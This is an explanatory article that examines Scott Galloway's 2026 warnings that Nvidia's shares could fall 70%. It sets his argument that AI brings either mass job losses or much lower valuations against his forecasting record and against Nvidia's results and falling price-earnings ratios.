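# Scott Galloway's prediction that Nvidia could fall 70%

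## What Galloway said about Nvidia in March 2026

In a podcast episode dated March 19, 2026, Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business, spoke of Nvidia's share price falling by 70%. Nvidia designs the leading chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and its market value was then about $4.3 trillion. More broadly, Galloway argued that either AI companies would destroy jobs on a vast scale or their shares would lose much of their value. He put these companies at roughly 40% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies weighted by market value.

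The podcast was *Inside Economics*, from the research firm Moody's Analytics. *Scott Galloway, the Optimistic Pessimist* (Moody's Analytics, 2026) was episode 263 and ran for about an hour. The firm's chief economist, Mark Zandi, hosted it with his deputy, Cris deRitis, and Marisa DiNatale, who heads global forecasting. Their published description of the episode covers the conflict in Iran, AI, and, at greatest length, the transfer of wealth from the young to the old. It doesn't mention Nvidia or any forecast for share prices, so Galloway probably made the remark in passing.

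Galloway is an entrepreneur and commentator as much as an academic. He founded L2, Red Envelope, Prophet and the AI training firm Section. Section's event page, *2026 Predictions with Scott Galloway* (2025), also lists his bestselling books and his podcasts, including *Pivot* with the journalist Kara Swisher. He has not always been gloomy about Nvidia; according to the same page, he had predicted that 2025 would belong to Nvidia and to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He also makes predictions partly to provoke a useful conversation. "Our objective isn't to be right — though that helps," he wrote in *2026 Predictions* (Galloway, 2025).

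### Why Nvidia stands for the AI boom

Nvidia's best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first built to draw video-game images. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026) describes the company as the maker of the leading processors that data centers use to train and run AI models.

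The buyers are mostly large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. IBTimes Australia (2026) described technology giants spending billions of dollars on Nvidia's GPUs as they race one another. Nvidia's revenue comes from these companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them). Its shares are therefore an unusually direct bet on whether that spending will continue, since an investor does not have to guess which AI model or application will win.

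Nvidia held its yearly conference, GTC, in the week of the podcast. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke there of as much as $1 trillion in revenue through 2027 from two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. The shares did not respond as investors had hoped, according to Value the Markets' *Nvidia Shares Decline as Market Conditions Shift* (2026), and oil prices were rising at the same time. Some months before, Galloway had written in *How Does the End Begin?* (2025) that if the AI boom was a bubble about to pop, Nvidia and OpenAI would "likely be ground zero".

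### A conditional, a warning or a forecast

The published wording of Galloway's March remark comes from Benzinga's *Nvidia Could Crash Over 70%, Warns Scott Galloway*. The headline makes 70% the minimum fall, but the first paragraph makes it the maximum, saying Galloway predicted that stocks like Nvidia could fall "by as much as 70%". Benzinga puts neither phrase in quotation marks, but it does quote Galloway directly as saying, "If Nvidia goes down 70%, everyone's going to feel it."

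That sentence is a conditional. It describes what would happen if Nvidia's shares fell, without predicting whether they will. It would be no less true if the shares doubled.

A warning also implies that the speaker thinks the event is likely enough to deserve attention. Warnings usually use "could", which is hard to prove wrong because almost any share could fall 70%. A forecast commits the speaker to an outcome. It needs a size and a date, and preferably a probability, so that readers can later tell whether it failed.

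Benzinga's story mixes all of these. Its first paragraph combines "predicting", which suggests a forecast, with "could", which suggests a warning, and its only evidence about Nvidia in particular is the conditional statement. The accompanying comparison with Amazon's 97% fall in the early 2000s shows that Galloway thinks very large falls are possible even for companies that later thrive, but not that he expects one at Nvidia.

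Benzinga also reports that Galloway strongly believes a severe market correction is "imminent" and more likely than mass job destruction. This is a forecast, but it is about AI companies as a group, and the wording is the reporter's.

His statements on other occasions are consistent with this. In the October 2025 essay he presented a collapse in share prices and a collapse in employment as alternatives, without saying which he expected, and worked through what would happen if ten AI-linked companies lost half their value. A month later Fortune (2025) reported his warning on his podcast *Prof G Markets* that investors would have "nowhere to hide" if OpenAI collapsed financially. His list of predictions for 2026 included a correction in AI stocks and a "siege" of Nvidia and OpenAI by cheaper competitors, but no figure for how far Nvidia's shares would drop.

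Galloway came closest to a proper forecast in June 2026, after the Moody's episode. Jeremy Phillips, an investor who holds Nvidia shares and disagrees with Galloway, described it in a 24/7 Wall St. column, *Scott Galloway Predicts AI Valuations Will Crater 50-70% Within 24 Months* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips quotes Galloway as giving two alternatives, "labor chaos" or valuations falling "by 50, 60, 70%", and adding, "I absolutely think it's the latter." The 24-month limit appears in Phillips's account but not in the quoted sentence. If Phillips has it right, the forecast runs until about June 2028.

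| Statement | What would fall | By how much | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2025 (Galloway) | Ten AI-linked companies | Half, as an "if" | No date |
| Yearly predictions, December 2025 (Galloway) | AI stocks | No figure | During 2026 |
| Moody's podcast, March 2026 (Benzinga) | Nvidia | 70%, as an "if" | No date |
| *Prof G Markets*, June 2026 (Phillips) | AI companies | 50% to 70% | Within 24 months |

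The evidence therefore suggests that Galloway forecast a steep fall in AI shares and gave a warning that used a 70% fall in Nvidia as its example. It does not show that he predicted Nvidia would fall 70%. It is reasonable to infer that prediction from his views, because if AI companies lose 50% to 70% and Nvidia is ground zero, Nvidia's loss should be close to 70%. But this inference combines remarks he made months apart, and he did not draw that conclusion in any of them.

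### What the claim leaves out

Galloway gave no starting price, deadline or probability, so anyone who treats his March remark as a forecast has to supply them.

The natural starting price for a 70% fall is the price on the day of the episode. Value the Markets reported during trading on March 20 that the shares had fallen about 3.5% to near $172, and AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* gives that day's closing price as $172.70. These figures imply a close between $178 and $179 on March 19. A 70% fall from that close would take the shares to a little under $54.

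The same fall looks more dramatic in market value, which is share price times number of shares. The Motley Fool Australia's *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Share Price and News* listed Nvidia at $4.42 trillion that week. Dividing that by the March 17 close of $181.94 gives about 24.3 billion shares. On March 19 the market value was about $4.3 trillion. A 70% fall would remove about $3 trillion and leave about $1.3 trillion.

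Investors usually judge whether a share price is high by its price-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by yearly profit per share. The Motley Fool Australia lists Nvidia's profit over the past year as $4.90 a share, so the ratio was about 36 at $178 and would be 11 at $54 if profit stayed the same.

In October 2025, Galloway gave a ratio of 35 for his ten AI-linked companies, against 52 for the ten largest stocks at the height of the dot-com bubble. Both ratios used forecast profits, and the 35 used profits expected 24 months ahead, so it is not comparable with Nvidia's 36. If profits are growing, a share that costs 35 times its future profit is more expensive than one that costs 36 times its current profit.

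The starting price is also open to interpretation, because investors usually measure a crash from peak to trough, as the percentage lost between a share's highest price and its later lowest price. ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026* reports a high of $195.56 in February and a low of $165.17 on March 30, a fall of 15.5%. Measured from March 19, the fall to the same low was only about 7%.

If Galloway meant a fall from Nvidia's share price on the day of the podcast, a 70% drop would take it to just under $54. Measured from the highest price in the year before the podcast, $212.19, the same drop would take it to about $64, and that threshold rises with each new high. *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* (Baker, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Nvidia had lost close to $2 trillion, or 30% of its value at the October peak. Those figures imply it was still worth about as much as on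 the day of the podcast, or slightly more.

The claim has no deadline, so it can never be proven wrong. If the shares are at $300 in 2030, a defender can say that the crash is still coming, and a fall of this size is much easier to imagine for almost any company over a long enough period. The June statement gives a 24-month deadline for AI companies as a group, but applying it to the March remark about Nvidia would be a guess.

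The missing probability is the more serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the remark. If Galloway thought a 70% fall had a one in ten chance, that would be alarming for a company of Nvidia's size and well worth saying on a podcast, but the fall would still very probably not happen. If he thought the chance was eight in ten, the absence of such a fall would count heavily against him. Even when he said "absolutely" in June, he was expressing confidence about which of two alternatives was likelier, without giving a probability for either.

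### Which companies make up the 40%

Benzinga's account of the podcast puts the AI "sector" at roughly 40% of the S&P 500. Official classifications of the index have no such sector, and the figure seems to have originally been the share held by the ten largest stocks of any kind, which Galloway put at 40% of the index's market value in an October 2025 essay. That share would apply to AI only if all ten were AI companies.

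Most of them have some claim to be called AI companies. The core of the group is the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Benzinga's *Just 10 Stocks Now Make Up Over Of S&P 500* (May 2026) cites figures from the market commentator The Kobeissi Letter, which put the top ten at a record 41% of the index and the seven alone at about 35%. The top ten's share was 14 percentage points higher than at the peak of the dot-com bubble, which implies about 27% then. But Apple earns most of its money from phones and Tesla from cars, and neither depends on AI spending the way Nvidia does. Companies that mainly sell AI or its equipment would make up well below 35% of the index.

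Galloway's own list, the "Mag 10", consists of the Magnificent Seven plus the chip companies AMD and Broadcom and the software company Palantir. He picked these for their connection with AI, whereas the top ten is ranked by market value, so the two lists may differ. But in the essay he calculated that halving the value of the Mag 10 would take 20% off the S&P 500, which is correct only if the Mag 10 makes up 40% of the index. Halving the value of the Magnificent Seven, which make up 35%, would take off 17.5%.

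Barchart's *The S&P 500's Price Is Getting Better Every Week* puts the share higher, at 52%, by counting the 25 largest stocks, but a list that long has little to do with AI. Galloway has also used the 40% figure more loosely than in his essay. In an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, summarized in *Scott Galloway: AI Wasn't Built For You*, he applied it to the part of the index "directly or tangentially" related to AI, which could include a utility that powers data centers or a bank that lends to them.

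The exact membership may not matter much for Galloway's purpose. On any of the lists, a handful of technology companies makes up a third or more of the index, and an ordinary index fund spreads its owner's money less widely than it used to. Fortune (2025), in an investors' guide, called such a fund "largely a bet on a few globally massive tech platforms". The membership matters more for his claim about jobs, because the profits that AI has to produce depend on how many of these companies need AI to justify their share price.

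## Galloway's argument: mass job losses or much lower share prices

Galloway's case against AI share prices is mostly an argument about labor. In his view, customers will pay enough for AI to justify those prices only if it lets them do without a great many employees, and he doubts that it will. He has not set this out step by step, but his essay of October 2025 and his remarks of March and June 2026 supply the pieces. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

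1. The share prices of AI companies assume that AI will bring in, or save, very large sums within a few years. (Mostly assumed.)
2. Most of that money must come from customers' savings on labor, because AI has produced few new things that people pay for. (Argued.)
3. Savings that large would mean job losses without precedent. (Argued, with arithmetic.)
4. Job losses on that scale will not happen. (Mostly assumed.)
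5. So the money will not arrive, and the share prices must fall. (The conclusion.)

In October 2025 Galloway put the sum at $1 trillion over two years, in extra revenue or lower costs, for his ten AI-linked companies. He didn't show how he reached that figure, but *Bubble.ai* (Galloway, 2024) explains an earlier, smaller one. When he wrote it, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had gained $3 trillion in market value during the AI boom, and forecasters expected generative AI to add $20 billion to their cloud sales that year. Investors were therefore paying about $150 for each dollar of AI revenue. Before the boom they had paid between $4 and $10 for each dollar of these companies' revenue, and at similar ratios a $3 trillion gain requires roughly another $500 billion of revenue a year. The calculation is reasonable, but it attributes the whole gain to AI, even though all three companies had other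 growing businesses.

Galloway argues that the money must come from labor because there are few other sources. Phillips reports him saying in June 2026 that AI had failed to yield meaningful new products that earn revenue, apart from large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). That leaves efficiency, which Galloway likes to call "Latin for layoffs". His argument omits advertising, from which Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue. If AI helps them choose better ads, that revenue rises without anyone losing a job.

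Some of Galloway's evidence either counts against his argument or is neutral. He cited an analysis by his own firm in which work-related requests fell from 47% of ChatGPT use in 2022 to 27% in 2025, and his co-host Ed Elson concluded that AI was mostly affecting people's personal lives. But total use grew so much over that period that the number of work-related requests must have risen many times over, as two readers suggested under the essay.

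### The arithmetic of job losses

Galloway calculates that if the companies deliver $1 trillion in cost-cutting and the average white-collar worker earns $100,000, 10 million people would lose their jobs, adding about 6 percentage points to the US unemployment rate. By June 2026 he estimated 5 to 7 million layoffs among 75 million workers whose jobs AI could affect. Phillips gives this as 10% of those workers, although 7 million is closer to 9%. He doesn't say why the estimate had fallen by 30% to 50% since October.

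This calculation could understate or overstate the job losses. An AI company can't charge customers everything they save, because they would then have no reason to buy. If customers kept half the savings, $1 trillion of AI revenue would require $2 trillion of savings, or 20 million jobs by Galloway's method. On the other hand, an employee costs more than their salary, so fewer job cuts would produce the same savings. AI companies also sell worldwide, so the losses would not all be American.

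The losses also may not be unprecedented, the word Benzinga used to describe Galloway's view. The United States lost more than 8 million jobs in and after the recession that began in late 2007, and unemployment reached 10%. Adding 6 points to the April 2026 rate of 4.3% gives about the same figure. The cause would be new, though, because companies would be cutting these workers while their own sales grew.

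Galloway gives the least support for his premise that the job losses will not happen, although the choice between the two outcomes depends on it. In October 2025 he left the question open and quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. By June 2026 Galloway had settled on falling share prices. His reason may be that the job losses had not shown up. Prof G Media's *REPLAY*, a recorded talk from 2026 between Galloway and the economist Noah Smith, is described as explaining why "the AI job apocalypse keeps failing to arrive". A slow start is some evidence that the losses will not happen, but share prices reflect profits many years ahead, and losing fewer than one in ten exposed jobs over several years is plausible.

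### Whether the two outcomes are the only ones

Even if every premise about labor is right, the choice between "labor chaos" and a crash leaves out the possibility that both happen. AI might replace millions of workers but become so cheap that its makers keep little of the savings, so employment and share prices would fall together. Galloway has described something close to this. Phillips reports Galloway's prediction that China could make share prices fall sooner by "dumping" cheap language models on the American market, and cheap models would also make it easier to replace workers.

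There might also be neither mass job losses nor much lower share prices if revenue comes from sources that Galloway discounts. In May 2026 one of the hosts of his podcast said that Anthropic's annualised revenue was heading for $40 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, according to the transcript in StationLM's *The AI Boom Is Headed For A Reckoning* (2026). Another year at that rate would take Anthropic to $400 billion. Such growth can't be relied on, but at rates like these a claim that AI earns too little can quickly go out of date.

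Phillips objects that demand is already visible. OpenAI's finance chief has said that computing capacity is sold out through the end of 2027, and the chipmaker Broadcom has orders reaching into 2028. Phillips therefore expects the leading shares to fall 30% to 40% at some point in this cycle, rather than 50% to 70%. His evidence is good for chipmakers' near-term sales. It is weaker against Galloway's doubt that the buyers of all this computing will ever earn enough from it, because large orders show only what buyers expect to earn.

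The premises also don't establish how far prices should fall. Galloway seems to have taken his range from history. In *Scott Galloway warns of ‘nowhere to hide’ in markets*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports him noting that Meta, Netflix and Nvidia had each lost between 50% and 70% within 12 months. These precedents make a 70% fall conceivable for Nvidia regardless of one's view about jobs.

### "Corporate Ozempic"

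The Benzinga headline about the March podcast mentioned both the 70% fall and Galloway's description of AI as "corporate Ozempic". Ozempic is a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, and it works largely by reducing their desire to eat. In *Corporate Ozempic* (Galloway, 2024), published that February, he argued that AI was similarly reducing companies' desire to hire.

His evidence was that companies were laying people off while making record profits. By his count, technology companies cut 260,000 jobs in 2023, while Meta's revenue rose 16% and Alphabet's 9%. He thought overhiring during the pandemic could explain the layoffs of late 2022, but not those still under way 18 months later. He suspected that AI was responsible and that chief executives were keeping quiet about it, like people who take Ozempic and credit a gluten-free diet. He wrote that their denials first made him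 suspicious. The denials are thin evidence, since executives whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI would also deny that it was the cause.

He explained the phrase again in October 2025 to personnel managers at the UNLEASH World conference. UNLEASH's report *Scott Galloway* gives the example of companies that used to think growing 15% meant hiring 10% to 12% more people. With AI, their chief executives wonder whether they need to hire at all.

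The metaphor explains why customers would pay for AI, which supports the premise that the money comes from labor. But it fits badly with the premise that large savings require mass job losses. A company of 1,000 people that plans to grow 15% would once have hired 100 to 120 more. If AI makes those hires unnecessary, the company saves $10 million to $12 million a year, at the average salary Galloway uses, without dismissing anyone. The harm falls on people looking for work, such as recent graduates. Across enough companies it could be serious, but it would appear as weak hiring, which is less dramatic than 10 million layoffs.

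In 2024 Galloway also saw the idea as good news for shareholders. He expected chief executives to admit within several quarters that they were doing more business with fewer people, and their companies' shares to soar when they did. He called Nvidia's chips legal performance-enhancing drugs for corporations, and he thought AI would ultimately create jobs because small new companies could use it to compete with large old ones. He now uses the same phrase while forecasting falling share prices. The two positions are consistent if he believes that AI does help companies do more with fewer people, but much less than share prices assume.

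### The comparison with Amazon

According to Benzinga, Galloway likened a crash in Nvidia to the 97% fall in Amazon's shares after the dot-com boom. Amazon's closing price fell slightly less, by 94.4%, from a high of $106.69 in December 1999 to a low of $5.97 in September 2001, before adjustment for a later share split. Intraday prices give a fall of about 95%. Benzinga does not put the 97% in quotation marks, so the mistake may be the reporter's. The difference matters a little more than it seems to, because an investor keeps $3 of every $100 after a 97% fall and $5.60 after a 94.4% fall.

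The comparison does counter one common defense of AI shares, that the technology is real. The internet was real too, and Amazon became one of its greatest successes. Amazon's shareholders still lost nearly everything on paper within two years, even though its sales grew throughout.

Someone who bought Amazon shares at their 1999 peak had to wait until October 2009 to break even, but by May 2024, when Galloway wrote "Bubble.ai", the shares stood at more than 30 times that peak. If Nvidia followed the same course, a 70% fall would mean a terrible decade for recent buyers but would matter little to those who held on. But people remember Amazon because it recovered, and they tend to forget the many dot-com companies that fell just as far and then vanished. Galloway made this point in 2024, when he warned that anyone expecting Amazon's returns from Nvidia should also accept the risk of Pets.com,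 an online pet shop that closed in 2000.

Amazon is an odd match for Nvidia, because it was a retailer that lost $1.4 billion in 2000, whereas Nvidia is a hardware supplier with enormous profits. In the 2024 essay, Galloway also compared Nvidia with Cisco, which is a closer match. Cisco made much of the equipment that the internet runs on, and investors regarded it as the safe way to bet on the internet. Its shares rose fortyfold between 1995 and 2000, then lost almost 90% of their value and didn't regain their old peak until December 2025. Galloway noted that spectacular profit growth had driven Nvidia's rise, while Cisco had benefited from a temporary rush to replace computer systems before the year 2000. Even so, Cisco is the more worrying precedent for Nvidia shareholders, because its shares took about 25 years to recover even though the business remained sound.

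### From an undated bubble to a 24-month forecast

Galloway first made the two halves of this argument separately. In February 2024 he wrote about AI replacing workers, without predicting a crash. In May 2024 he wrote in "Bubble.ai" that AI shares were in a bubble, but he hardly mentioned jobs lost to AI. He said he could not tell when the bubble would burst. "Nobody knows what will happen," he wrote, advising readers to diversify and not to try to time the market. He listed famous investors who had bet against bubbles too early and suffered for it.

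That caution was useful to his readers, because anyone who sold over the word "bubble" missed a gain of around two-thirds. Nvidia's shares rose from about $106 at the close on the day of the essay, adjusted for a later split, to about $178 on the day of the Moody's podcast in March 2026. A 70% fall from the March price would have taken the shares to roughly half their price when he first called them a bubble.

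By October 2025 Galloway had combined the two halves of his argument, predicting that either jobs or market value would be lost, and a month later he added a deadline. *Scott Galloway fears a market crash or social crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his forecast that within 12 months there would be either "chaos in the labor markets" or a correction that could cut the Magnificent Seven in half. So the June 2026 forecast is not his only one with a deadline, though it might appear so from the podcast and the essays alone.

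The 12 months ended in mid-November 2026 and the seven had not halved in value, so the share price forecast failed, at least on timing. Nvidia had fallen steeply from its October peak but was still worth about as much as in March. The forecast of chaos in the labor markets is harder to judge because Galloway didn't say how to measure it.

The trigger Galloway expected also kept changing. In May 2024 he imagined a large company outside technology, such as Walmart or JPMorgan, announcing that AI had not paid off and that it was cutting back, with others following within weeks. In November 2025 he thought the most likely cause was the financial collapse of OpenAI, because the share prices of Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Microsoft depended on contracts and looser understandings with companies like it. In his predictions that December, he named China. These triggers don't exclude one another, but since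 he kept naming new ones, he is probably more confident that prices are too high than about what will bring them down.

In March 2026 Galloway again gave no date. In June he forecast a fall of 50% to 70% within 24 months, or by early June 2028, which Phillips called his most aggressive forecast yet. The top of that range is higher than in his November 2025 forecast, but he allowed twice as much time for the fall.

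Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 in a scandal over his personal conduct. The next day, Galloway (2026) wrote in *Spy vs. AI* that things were "going to get much worse", meaning the damage to national security. He described Nvidia's board as a rubber stamp, with directors who had served for almost 15 years on average and none with significant experience of national security. Huang was soon back in charge, and Galloway discussed his future again in an interview posted on December 5 (Acosta, 2026, *Scott Galloway on Jensen Huang’s week*). A weak board is a good reason to worry about a company, but it has nothing to do with whether AI replaces workers. If the scandal made Nvidia's shares fall, the cause would be separate from Galloway's argument about jobs.

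### Galloway's record on market forecasts

Galloway's best-known successful prediction was that Amazon would buy the grocer Whole Foods, which it did in 2017. He was less accurate about Amazon's own value. Elmer-DeWitt (2015), in *If You Only Watch One Video Today…*, praised him for admitting on television that he had been wrong to predict a decline.

Galloway's forecasts most like the one about Nvidia concern shares he thought far too expensive. In January 2018 he predicted that the online furniture shop Wayfair would crash, and he marked this "Wrong" when he reviewed that year's list. He then predicted that Tesla would fall below $100 a share and that another company would buy it during 2019. AlphaStreet noted that this didn't happen, and the shares never came close to $100 that year. In October 2019 he put Tesla on a list of companies that would disappear or lose 80% of their value. Within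 weeks Tesla reported a profit and its shares jumped. Teslarati reported that he conceded, "I was wrong on Tesla!" The shares rose more than eightfold in 2020.

Galloway was clearly right about WeWork, which rented out shared offices. He attacked its valuation in August 2019, shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public. WeWork abandoned the sale the following month and went bankrupt in 2023. He also did well with a broader prediction for 2022, which *2022 Predictions Review* (Galloway, 2022) lists under the heading "Fundamentals and Valuations Reunite". Technology shares fell heavily that year, and the Nasdaq Composite lost about a third of its value. His forecast that 2025 would belong to Nvidia and OpenAI was fairly accurate, at least for Nvidia, whose shares rose by more than a third.

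This list is too short to give a success rate, and it contains the forecasts that journalists or Galloway himself found worth recalling. He was right about WeWork, which lost huge sums and needed new investors to survive. He was wrong about Amazon and Tesla, whose share prices he thought absurd, because he underestimated how fast the businesses would grow to justify them. Nvidia resembles Amazon and Tesla more than it resembles WeWork. To his credit, Galloway publishes his mistakes, which most forecasters avoid doing. But he has also been tempted to treat a failed prediction as still open because it had no date. He wrote that his failed forecast that Amazon would buy Nordstrom or Carrefour "could be a 'not yet'".

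### Others who expect a fall, for different reasons

Several people with longer careers in finance also expect AI shares to fall, and none of them needs the premises about jobs.

In a 2024 letter to clients, *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!*, Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, wrote that revolutionary technologies from canals to the internet had all set off stock market bubbles, which burst before the technology changed the world. On this view, share prices could crash even if AI succeeds completely. Research that Galloway cited in October 2025 found that bubbles were common but not universal, accompanying 37 of 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000.

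The economist Stephen Roach also starts from history, but looks at spending instead of share prices. *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026) cites a tabulation of planned data centers that would cost some $10 trillion by 2032, or 3.6% of US economic output over seven years. Spending on canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms averaged 1.1%. Roach concludes that the construction won't happen. This bears on Nvidia more directly than Galloway's argument does, because Nvidia can't sell chips for data centers that are never built. However, the average includes some very large booms. Galloway's essay put British railway investment in the 1840s at 15% to 20% of output, and the country built the railways even though that boom ended badly.

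Aswath Damodaran's warning is the most relevant here because it specifically concerns Nvidia's price. Damodaran teaches finance at New York University, where Galloway also works, and is known for valuing companies from the cash they can be expected to produce. The same method can be used to work out what future would justify a given share price. In November 2025, Lichtenberg reports, Damodaran found that Nvidia's price implied revenue of a trillion dollars or more, with gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 80% forever. That would make Nvidia "the greatest company ever", and Damodaran did not believe it would happen. For the industry as a whole, the investment under way would pay off only if AI products and services brought in about $4 trillion. That is four times Galloway's figure from a month before, although the two figures did not measure quite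 the same thing.

Damodaran's general explanation for such prices, in his slides on AI, is that the prospect of a big market excites both entrepreneurs and investors. Each company's plan may look sensible alone, but if ten companies each have a share price that assumes a fifth of the market, at least five will disappoint. This can happen without fraud or stupidity, and whether or not workers lose their jobs.

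The two professors' agreement is less independent than it looks. They have known each other for 25 years, Damodaran is a regular guest on Galloway's podcast, and Galloway had already cited Damodaran's work in "Bubble.ai", a calculation that Nvidia could justify its share price only by dominating a second market as large as the one for AI chips. Nvidia's AI chip sales then grew so quickly that it didn't need the second market, at least to justify its May 2024 price.

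Damodaran has since become more careful about the timing but no more optimistic. In the May 2026 interview that StationLM transcribed, he said he expected a painful correction that would "look nothing like the 2001 correction", because it would also hit data center employment and demand for power. He said AI was still an expense for most S&P 500 companies, not yet a source of profit. He also said that an investor who keeps disagreeing with the market has to ask, by the third or fourth time, what has changed. But he trusts expectations more when people have put money behind them, and by August he had acted on his own expectations. *NYU "Dean Of Valuation" Exits Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) reported that he had sold all his Nvidia shares.

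## The case that Nvidia's profits support its share price

Many investors came to the opposite conclusion from Damodaran, who had sold Nvidia shares. They argue that share prices rise faster than profits in a bubble, but Nvidia's profits have risen faster than its share price. The shares rose more than twelvefold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in July. Over roughly the same period, yearly profit rose about 27-fold, from $4.4 billion to $120 billion. That increase looks especially large because Nvidia's profit more than halved in 2022. But profit still grew faster when measured from a year earlier, rising about twelvefold while the share price rose about sixfold.

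The gap between Nvidia's profits and its share price widened in 2026. At the time of the Moody's podcast in March, Nvidia had earned $4.90 a share over the previous year. By November the figure was $8.39, or 71% more, though it uses a slightly different definition of profit. Yet the shares had fallen 23%, from about $178 in March to $136.81 during trading on December 4, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026).

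This argument and Galloway's can both be right for a while, because this one is about Nvidia's own accounts and his is about what its customers can earn. Nvidia books a profit when it sells a chip, whether or not the buyer ever makes money from it.

### The results for the quarter ended October 25, 2026

Nvidia announced its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 on November 17, five days after Huang's resignation. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

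| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data center revenue | $51.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Net income | $31.9 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.30 | $2.46 | $2.70 |

Analysts had expected Nvidia to report revenue of $109.1 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Blackwood (2026) calculated in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data centers supplied about 93% of the quarter's revenue.

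The profit also seems to have come from selling chips rather than from gains on Nvidia's large stakes in AI companies, which can inflate a quarter's net income. Operating income, which excludes those gains, was $77.5 billion. Taxing that at the 16% to 18% Nvidia expects for the year leaves roughly the $65.3 billion in net income it reported.

For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%. Analysts had expected $125 billion, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). But the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%, whereas quarterly revenue had just risen 20%.

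Nvidia also expects a gross margin of only 71% to 72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion, according to the outlook in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Together these figures imply an operating profit of about $82 billion, which is more than in the October quarter but about 2% less per week. Nvidia's forecast therefore implies a pause in profit growth after a year in which profits doubled.

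The pause may not happen. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7% more. If it beats its January forecast by as much, revenue would rise about 6% instead of falling 2%. The forecast also includes no sales of data center processors to China, so any such sales would add to revenue.

### The forecast of 75% growth in fiscal 2028

Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw its forecast of 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Colette Kress, the finance chief and then also interim chief executive, raised it to 75%. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that she was interim chief executive for less than two weeks before the board reinstated Huang on November 23.

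Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue is on course to pass $400 billion, so 75% growth would bring it to more than $700 billion. If Kress is right, Nvidia will then be most of the way to the $1 trillion in revenue that Damodaran thought out of reach. But his calculation also required a gross margin of 80%, and Nvidia's margin is falling.

For the forecast to be met, growth must speed up again. Starting from the January quarter's weekly rate, revenue would have to rise 16% to 20% in every quarter of fiscal 2028. That is possible, since Nvidia has recently grown that fast. According to Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, Nvidia's managers say supply is limiting them, and they expect revenue to grow more slowly than customer demand, which they say is growing roughly 100% a year.

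### How the price-earnings ratio fell

Investors quote two versions of Nvidia's price-earnings ratio, one using profit over the past year and one using forecast profit, usually for the next 12 months. The second is much lower because analysts expect profit to keep growing quickly. Both fell by more than half between March and December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Price over past year's profit | Price over forecast profit |
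|---|---|---|---|
| March | about $178 | 36 | about 20 |
| July 8 | about $197 | – | 18 |
| October 6 (record) | about $241 | 34 | – |
| Early November | $186.64 | – | 13 |
| November 20 | $125.53 | 15 | 8.2 |
| December 4 | $136.81 | 16 | about 9 |

The forecasts come from different compilers and may not cover the same months, so small differences between rows mean little. The March forecast ratio of 19.6 times expected profit, slightly below the S&P 500's ratio, comes from Particle.news' *Nvidia’s Valuation Hits Pre-AI Low as Stock Sheds Nearly 20%*, an undated summary whose figures fit late March. The December ratios use the December 4 price and the November profit figures.

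Bloomberg reported in July that Nvidia was trading at 18 times forecast profit, its lowest multiple since early 2019, well before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. The S&P 500 traded at more than 20 times forecast profit and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 at almost 23. About half the companies in the S&P 500, including the chocolate maker Hershey, were more expensive than Nvidia by this measure, although analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow faster than that of all but three companies in the index. Analysts had been raising their forecasts for Nvidia's profit while its shares fell.

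At their October record, the shares cost about 35% more than in March, but the ratio of price to past profit was slightly lower, at 34, because profit had grown even faster. *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026) puts the median since 2014 at 45. Anyone who judged only by this ratio would have seen no warning of the fall that followed. *Nvidia’s stock selloff* (Zaidi, 2026) reported that by November 11 the ratio of price to forecast profit was 12.1, the lowest since October 2012. That ratio fell by another third within ten days.

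### The comparison with Cisco's ratio

Optimists can answer the Cisco comparison with the same arithmetic. Cisco was worth about $550 billion at its peak in March 2000, and it earned about $2.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended that July. Its ratio of market value to earnings was therefore around 200, more than five times Nvidia's in March 2026, when Nvidia was worth $4.3 trillion.

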